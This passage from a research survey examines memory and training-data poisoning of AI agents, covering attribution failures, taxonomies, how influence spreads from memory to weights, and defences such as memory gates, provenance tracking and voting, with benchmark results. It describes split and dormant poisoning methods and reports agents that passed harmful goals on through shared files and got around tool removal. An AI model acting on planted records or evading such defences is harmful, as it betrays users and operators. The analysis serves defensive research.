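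The survey also claims to prove that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the defence reads only its own layer and that the attack leaves no trace outside its own, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions. Many attacks cross layers, including several that the survey describes.

Other proposals partly overlap with this one. Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and forgetting or rollback. These phases show where a defender could intervene, but only for memory. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 classes of attack by the trust boundary each crosses, such as the boundary around an agent's memory or its tools. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) links the affected component to the boundary crossed and the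 security property violated. *AgentEvolver* (2026), which is about making agents more capable, compares methods by what they change and the stage at which they change it.

Sorting attacks by component can still reproduce the two-stage split. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) places poisoned training data at a "model boundary", which attackers exploit during development, and places poisoned memory and prompt injection at a "context boundary", which they exploit at runtime. These boundaries closely match the old stages. The context boundary also groups a planted memory with an instruction that disappears when the session ends, which is why the list of seven separates context from memory.

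### Blaming the wrong part

Misidentifying which part of the system an attack changed can waste a repair. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which three agents write reports using a shared document store. An attacker uploads one fake compliance policy, which leads the agents to include an identifier that the real rules forbid, such as a customer or patient number. The store also holds 90 genuine documents, and the agents' output goes back into it after each session.

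The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Of these, 65 passed two of the safety classifiers at every check and made violations more common. Those 65 raised the violation rate by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points across the five models tested. In longer runs with 14 of the more effective documents, the share of output without a violation fell to about 19% of its starting level within five sessions and was no higher after 20.

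Two of the four classifiers detected nothing. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the documents' cases when they checked the final reports, so the paper's abstract is wrong to report that all four detected nothing.

Ahad and colleagues then took 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the harm, and gave the logs to three published methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure:

| How the method reads the log | Blamed the memory | Blamed the model | Called it ambiguous |
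|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| By binary search | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper says that the attribution system "confidently blamed the model" in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did so. The results do show that no method could reliably identify a poisoned memory.

The paper's main warning is that a company will retrain its model, leave the document in place, and see the violations return. The researchers rely on a theorem for this and don't report retraining a model to test it. The theorem compares a sound model that reads a poisoned store with a badly trained model that reads a clean one. If both produce the same output, someone who audits only the model can't tell them apart.

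The theorem doesn't apply to someone who also reads the documents the agents retrieved. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main test model cited the planted policy in its written reasoning, so an investigator who read that reasoning would have had a good lead.

The warning is still plausible. All five models, each from a different developer, followed the planted policies, so a retrained or replacement model might well do the same. Training a model specifically to leave out customer numbers might hide the problem, but the document would remain for the next model to read.

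How often companies make this mistake is unknown. Ahad and colleagues write that field data documents 31 organisations caught in this cycle, but the figure comes from Microsoft's report on AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which the 31 companies planted the memories.

Their own method for finding the cause is a version of the clean-copy test. It removes stored documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the violation stops. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios.

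### Eight cases under four schemes

The next table applies the four schemes to cases from earlier sections. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. "Persistence" follows MITRE's ATLAS, and "influence" is Barreno and colleagues' distinction between causative and exploratory attacks.

| Case | Stage | Persistence | Influence | State changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jailbreak | Deployment | No | Exploratory | Nothing lasting, or session context |
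| Tay | Deployment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test-time adaptation that accumulates | Deployment by access, training by effect | No, listed under Impact | Causative | Base weights or running averages |
| Coordinated ratings | Deployment by access, training by effect | Yes | Causative | Base weights of the next model |
| Poisoned logs | Deployment by access, training by effect | Yes | Causative, if the provider trains on them | Nothing until training, then base weights |
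| Hosted fine-tune that removes refusals | Both | Yes, though the customer needs no foothold | Causative | Adapter or a private copy of the weights |
| Memory planted by an outsider | Deployment | Yes | Depends on whether memory counts as learned | User or shared memory |
| Faulty lesson the agent wrote itself | Deployment, but no attacker | No, because there is no attacker | Depends on whether memory counts as learned | Memory or skills |

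The schemes differ most in the last two rows. Persistence covers only the planted memory, while sorting by state puts both rows together. But an operator who looks only at the state could delete a planted record and never check whether the attacker left others.

The state scheme gives adaptation and coordinated ratings nearly the same label. Yet bad pictures damage one running copy of a classifier, and the damage may fade as genuine pictures arrive, whereas bad ratings affect everyone who uses the next release. The extra facts about duration and reach are therefore needed to distinguish the two problems.

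The scheme handles poisoned logs poorly because it shows no change while the planted chat is in storage, which is when the chat is easiest to remove. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly counts storing a record as adaptation only if the agent later reuses it. A provider that adopts the scheme should list data awaiting training as a pending change to the weights.

Only the stage scheme gives Tay a definite label. The label is correct, since users acted on a released product, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft needed to delete some stored conversations, retrain the bot or just disable a "repeat after me" feature.

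### Influence that moves

The scheme's most serious problem is that an attack may not stay in the part it first changed. Suppose a drinks company plants a note in the memory of many people's assistants, instructing the assistants to recommend its brand. The assistants do so in ordinary conversations, and some of those users allow the provider to train on their chats. The next model may then learn to recommend the brand too. The influence would have moved from user memory to the session context, then through the logs into the base weights.

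This route could solve two problems for someone who wants to poison chat logs. An attacker who chats with an assistant can't write its replies, but a planted note can get the assistant to write the false claim itself. The chats would also come from genuine users' accounts, so banning suspicious accounts wouldn't keep the chats out of the training data. No published study appears to have tested the whole route. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found more evidence about how influence enters memory than about what happens after it moves into workflows, shared files or a model.

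Researchers have studied shorter moves, several of which Chen and colleagues describe:

- In work on a system called MAPLE-Guard, an agent promotes a poisoned private memory to a shared store, where agents that never saw the original attack reuse it.
- In EVOMAL, an agent imitates a planted skill and saves the imitation under a new name.
- In SkillJack, an agent turns poisoned records into a skill, and the bad behaviour survives after someone deletes the records.

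In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, agents with harmful goals saved those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the experimenters turned off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, measures how poison moves within a memory store. It counts an attack as persisting when the agent retrieves the original poisoned entry, and as propagating when the agent writes the poison into a new or previously harmless entry. An operator can remove poison that hasn't propagated by deleting the original entry, but otherwise has to find the copies too.

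Movement also makes the clean-copy test less reliable. If the drinks company's recommendation is in both a user's memory and the model's weights, clearing the memory alone or restoring the old weights alone won't stop it. A tester who tries each part separately could wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. Testing every combination solves this in principle, but $n$ suspect records have $2^n$ combinations, which is over a million for 20 records. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for attacks that spread across several documents.

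The best reply is to record the attack's path through the system instead of a single state, and to mark every part that still holds its influence so that each gets its own repair. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about deletion, which requires separate measures to remove a stored record, clear it from an agent's current plans and stop the agent from looking it up again. Recording a path takes more work than assigning one label, and the path will have gaps if a summary leaves unclear where a claim came from. But even an incomplete path shows the operator that deleting the original may not be enough.

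### Products with different parts

Another objection is that "memory" or "configuration" can mean something different in every product. Puppala and colleagues ran the same language model in eight agent designs and attacked each one over many turns. The average rate of security failures ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. In tests on two of the designs, turning off lasting memory reduced failures from some attacks by up to 35%. The main comparison covers all 14 classes of attack, including momentary ones, and assumes an attacker who can't reach the weights. The differences between designs, like the difference between OpenClaw and HERMES, suggest that a component's name doesn't reliably show how exposed it is.

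Memory kept outside a model's weights can still be hard to inspect. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, a system that stores its memory as a table of numbers and updates it as it runs, while its trained weights stay fixed. Nobody can read this table like a list of notes. To correct one fact, an operator would first have to work out which updates led the system to recall it.

These differences are a reason to fill in the table for each product instead of copying the usual answers. An operator of MemT-1.0 would still enter "user memory" or "shared memory", but would write "only by testing" in the inspection column. Two companies may then describe the same attack differently because it has different consequences for them. A fixed list like NIST's is therefore more convenient for counting attacks across an industry.

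### What an outsider can find out

A user or journalist usually can't see a provider's memory store or weights, as the uncertainty about Tay shows, but they can still narrow down the cause of a strange answer. If the answer disappears in a new session, the cause was probably in the conversation. If it continues for one user but not for a new account, that user's memory is a likely cause. If every account gets it, the cause could be shared memory, a configuration file or the weights, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

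The provider can run the clean-copy test on all of these parts if it has kept clean copies. Outsiders should leave the state as "unknown" until the provider publishes the result. They can call Tay a deployment-time attack without that result only because the stage label doesn't depend on what happened inside the bot.

### How the attacker got in

The scheme also leaves out the attacker's access, which Lin and colleagues use instead to group attacks on memory. Some attackers need to write to the agent's document collection, some need only to send the agent queries, and others only to change a web page it visits. All three kinds of attacker can leave the same false record in the same store, and the same deletion removes it in each case.

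To prevent another attack, the operator needs to know which of these happened. Restricting who can upload documents won't stop a hostile web page, nor will a warning label on web text stop a customer with an ordinary account. The record therefore needs a separate entry for the route, much as NIST lists an attacker's capabilities separately from the stage. For a faulty lesson, the entry would name the task it came from, which gives the operator somewhere to start even when there was no attacker.

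## What can be checked before user input becomes lasting?

Before user input changes a system's weights or memory, an operator can check where it came from, what it contains and how it affects the system's behaviour. A check that data must pass first is called a *gate*. The operator can admit the data, reject it, or hold it until more information is available. A provider may have months to check a chat log, but an agent that saves a memory within seconds doesn't allow that time unless its developer adds a delay.

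### Training with and without an item

The most direct check for weights is the *reject on negative impact* defence, which trains the model with and without a new item and compares the two versions. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried it on SpamBayes in 2008. For each new email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails from mail they already had. They trained one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compared the two filters' mistakes on the test emails. They did this with five random draws and averaged the results.

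Adding a dictionary attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers rejected every dictionary attack email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. No threshold worked for the focused attack, because its emails are designed to block one future bid, which isn't among the test emails.

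The method is practical for SpamBayes because training on 21 emails takes almost no time. A provider checking a million conversations this way, with five draws each, would need five million extra training runs of a language model.

Even with unlimited computing power, testing items one at a time could miss an attack that needs many of them. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor, but 250 succeeded. Each of the 250 would probably have passed a test on its own, and a test could have revealed the backdoor only if its data contained the trigger. Testing items in groups, such as everything from a set of suspicious accounts, takes less computing power and is more likely to reveal a combined effect, but the operator first has to suspect the right accounts.

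### Filtering logs, ratings and fine-tuning data

Inspecting the data takes much less compute than training on it. A provider can use a classifier or another language model to look for harmful text, near-duplicates and signs of coordinated accounts. This works best when the harm is visible in the text. For example, the safety model that Feng and colleagues tested flagged all 100 of their escalating conversations before the final request.

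A filter on user input can miss a false claim about an obscure subject because the claim can look like any other sentence. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on even ordinary instruction data weakened a model's refusals. If the provider retrains the filter on the traffic it screens, an attacker can try to poison the filter before attacking the model, as Huang, Chang and colleagues did with a safety classifier in simulation.

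Providers can also limit how much each user contributes, without judging the content. Kloft and Laskov's calculation shows how effective this can be for a detector that learns from traffic. For ratings, the limit has to apply to each topic. In the earlier example of a rare topic, honest users preferred the accurate answer by 16 to 4, so an attacker needs 13 votes to put the false answer ahead. That takes 13 accounts if each can rate a topic only once. If the provider only caps each account at 0.1% of a set of 10,000 ratings, two accounts are enough, because each can submit 10 ratings on the same topic.

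These limits work only if accounts are hard to get. They also don't help with hosted fine-tuning, where the customer is meant to supply all the data.

### Testing the new model before release

A provider can also test the trained model before releasing it. In May 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even if user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for sycophancy and let some users try new versions early. These commitments don't show how well the new process works.

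Such changes should help more with a broad fault than with a false answer on a rare topic. If an attack affects one question in a million and testers ask 10,000 typical questions, they have about a 1% chance of seeing it. The chance is higher if the provider keeps a list of suspicious claims from its logs and asks the new model about each one.

### Screening memories

An agent's developer can't run a long test before each memory, so most memory gates inspect the text of a record when the agent is about to save it. *MemPoison* tests how well this works with 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty:

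- *Direct.* One record contains the whole attack, such as the claim that the company's production API has moved to the attacker's address.
- *Split.* The attacker spreads the claim over several plausible records. One states that the company has two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address.
- *Dormant.* The record has no effect until a particular task comes up, like the instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outsider.

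The researchers generated 12,760 candidate cases, filtered them automatically, had people review 2,575, and kept 1,227. They ran these on ten language models with three designs of memory. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. The table shows the average rate for several defences, along with how often the agents did the task correctly when there was no attack:

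| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Check each record for consistency before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Have a language model judge each record before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Filter out unusually novel records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Give unreliable sources less weight at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
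| Combination of methods | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped about 90% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only 56% of the split ones and 64% of the dormant ones. *MemPoison* attributes this to the check's design, which examines each record before the pieces are combined or the triggering task arrives. Under defences of this kind, 38.6% of split attacks failed only because the agent never retrieved all the pieces together. When it did retrieve them all, 83.6% of the attacks succeeded.

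The blind spot may be narrower than this suggests. In the examples of all three levels, one record openly includes the attacker's address. A company that compared every new address with its own list would catch all three, however plausible the wording. This check wouldn't catch a false fact that contains nothing to look up, such as a wrong spending limit.

Screening records when the agent retrieves them also lets developers examine the pieces of a split attack together. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes combining a policy on what to save with a screen at retrieval, and reports that this defence greatly reduced the success of the GhostWriter attack. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for signs of coordination in the records' metadata as well as their text.

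A filter can only stop an attack that passes through it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* compared six defences on nine open models in 5,040 runs. The malicious instruction came from a document search, so the two filters that checked the user's messages missed it. Small classifiers that checked the document also failed to flag it, although three much stronger models detected it when used as judges. With security rules added to the agent's instructions, the attack still succeeded 77.8% of the time.

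The only defence that worked was removing the tool for reading saved memories, which cut the rate to zero for eight of the nine models. Removing the tool also takes away most of the reason for having a memory, and some models in other tests got around this defence by finding the original document again.

### A near-perfect detector that flagged honest work

An operator might let the agent save freely and watch for suspicious behaviour later. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) presents a detector that analyses the log of an agent's tool calls. It mainly checks whether the agent looks something up in memory before sending an email, which the agent must do if the attacker's address is available only from memory.

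The detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.99. A June 2026 version of the paper recommended using the clue as a first filter. The current version withdraws that advice because agents also look things up before sending honest emails. Across 13 models and 4,160 runs, the clue appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the test.

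The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.99 came from sessions that all contained an attack, and the detector only had to separate successful attacks from failed ones. An operator needs to separate attacks from normal work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks and the detector catches them all. At the lowest false-positive rate, it would also flag about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be false.

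Checking the recipient as well still produced many false alarms. A rule against unfamiliar outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate external business emails in one test, and the rule combined with the original clue still flagged 45%. The clue is also absent if the software loads memories automatically, because the agent then makes no tool call to look them up. Logging those automatic retrievals would make them visible again but wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

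Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, also found that older defences that search conversations for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. A design that separated text by its source flagged none and kept the model's acceptance of planted claims at 1.2% or below. But when direct instructions were reworded to remove their telltale form, they passed through the design's gates and worked 48% to 50% of the time.

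### Keeping track of a memory's ancestors

*Provenance* is a record of where something came from. The simplest version labels each memory with its writer and adds a cryptographic signature, so that nobody without the key can add a memory or change its label. But when an agent summarises a malicious web page, it signs the summary as the writer, so the signature is valid even though the record doesn't mention the page.

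Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, deal with this by also recording each memory's parents, meaning the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link gets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new memory. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for material from outside. A new memory $c$ takes the worst level among the parents $p$ whose links are stronger than a threshold $\tau$:

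$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p:\ w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p)$$

The agent can use any memory to answer a question, even an untrusted one. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money, the software checks the memories that supplied the details and blocks the action if any of them derives from an outside source.

Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link in a chain is stronger than $\tau$, the outside source's label reaches the end of the chain. This follows directly from the rule, so the protection depends on whether the links stay strong. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each further rewrite reduces the weight by 30%. The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22. With $\tau = 0.3$, the label is lost at that step and the memory counts as trusted by default. An attacker could also try to make the malicious parent look unimportant, or get the agent to write the memory without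 recording that parent.

Stricter settings close these gaps but have drawbacks. Setting $\tau = 0$ counts every parent with any recorded influence, which could spread distrust to memories that barely used the outside source. Refusing to act on memories with no recorded parents would block a legitimate reminder that the user saved directly.

In the main test, the system stopped all three types of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. A script played both the agent and the attacker, so the test shows that the rule works as designed but not how often it would protect a real agent. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with the system.

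Tracking individual details also allows more tasks to be completed than distrusting everything at once. In a simulation of 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, none were completed when a rule blocked every sensitive action, but nine were completed when each detail was checked separately. For example, the payment details could be taken from a trusted bill instead of the attacker's note.

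### What the proofs guarantee

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes one of two recent memory defences with mathematical guarantees. It limits how much a few bad memories can affect an answer. The system first rejects unsigned records. This stops somebody who has broken into the database, but not a user whose false claim the agent saves and signs. To limit such users, the system retrieves 20 candidate memories, picks five at random, and has the model answer from those. It does this five times, and a judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The system then returns an answer with the most common label.

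If one of the 20 memories is malicious, each draw of five includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. In the worst case, every draw that includes it produces a malicious answer. The chance that this happens in at least three of the five draws is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%$$

The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. When the agent itself wrote the malicious memory after an ordinary conversation, the defence cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. But the guarantee weakens quickly as malicious memories are added, with a bound of 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three. The split attacks in *MemPoison* use several records, so these weaker bounds apply to them. The defence also takes ten model calls to answer each question, instead of one.

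The proof also has a gap because the stated rule doesn't settle ties. With three possible labels, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones. If ties went to the attacker, the bound for one malicious memory would rise to about 37%. In the test, the judge had a known correct answer for each question, but an operator who could label answers that reliably in practice could simply discard the malicious ones. Comparing the model's answers with and without memory offers no guarantee, but it did at least as well in the same test, with a 3.8% success rate for the attacker.

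*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses confirmation instead of voting. The agent gets a placeholder in place of any text from web pages or tools, and a separate model with no access to tools reads the text. Before the agent can use a value from that text, a person or another model has to approve it after seeing the exact value, its source and the user's original request.

The proofs establish two properties. First, every detail that reaches a sensitive tool must be something the user typed or something approved, character for character, for that tool. Second, the agent behaves identically in two runs, whatever the hidden text contains, if both start from the same trusted state, with the same user inputs and random choices, and produce the same displays and decisions. The program Lean 4 checked the proofs for the single-user version, but the files are available only on request.

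The proofs assume that the software labels sources correctly, that nobody alters stored text, and that the display is accurate. They also treat every approval as correct, so if a user approves the attacker's API address because it looks plausible, the attacker gets the data even though the theorem holds. Approval covers the value and the tool but not the purpose, so an email address that the user approved for an invoice could later receive a financial report.

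The system also accepts whatever the user types without confirmation. If it treated the prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button as typed text, it would accept the company's instruction the same way.

Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks on the benchmark by Das and colleagues when the agent's own model or a small verifier made the decisions. They also let a shared memory skip confirmation once enough users have approved it. They prove that the risk of accepting a poisoned memory falls as the community grows, but only under explicit assumptions about the verifiers' accuracy and the number of identities an attacker controls.

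### Undoing a bad decision

Since every gate makes mistakes, an operator also needs a way to reverse them. For memory, the operator can delete the record, restore a *snapshot* (a saved copy of the whole store), or let records expire.

Deletion loses the least if the operator can find the record and everything the agent derived from it. The parent links in Ouyang and Hou's system would help with this search. The system deletes a record by adding a signed note that marks it as removed, and keeps the original in the log so that an intruder can't quietly rewrite the history. Keeping the original helps an investigation, but is a problem if a user wants the text erased completely.

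A company can restore a snapshot without searching for the malicious records, but this also discards good memories saved since the snapshot was taken. If the agent saved a malicious instruction in March and the company finds it in December, restoring a copy from February loses ten months of legitimate notes. A log of who wrote each record, which Sharma also recommends, would let the company remove only the records from the suspicious session.

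Expiry works even if nobody notices the attack. A 90-day limit would have removed the March instruction long before the year-end report, provided the agent hadn't renewed it. The same limit would delete a record of a user's allergy, so developers might reserve it for unconfirmed memories from outside sources.

Weights are harder to repair because training on one conversation changes many of them slightly, and later training changes the same ones again. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, loses every improvement made since. Retraining keeps the improvements but requires knowing which data was bad. If nobody knows the trigger, it is also hard to confirm that unlearning has removed the bad data's influence.

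It makes sense to be stricter about what enters a model's weights than about what enters its memory, and to keep training data and earlier model versions long enough to investigate. But keeping conversations longer increases the privacy risk to the people who wrote them.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act includes a rule for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops, and must take suitable measures against any that remain. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, and the later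 one to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The rule fits the agent that learned to give away refunds, although a shop's customer service agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk. It fits less well when an outsider plants a false claim, because that claim didn't start as one of the system's outputs. Another part of Article 15 covers deliberate attacks and requires measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data. Neither part mentions agent memory. A recruitment agent that saves notes about candidates while its weights stay fixed would fall under the feedback rule only if saving notes counts as continuing to learn.
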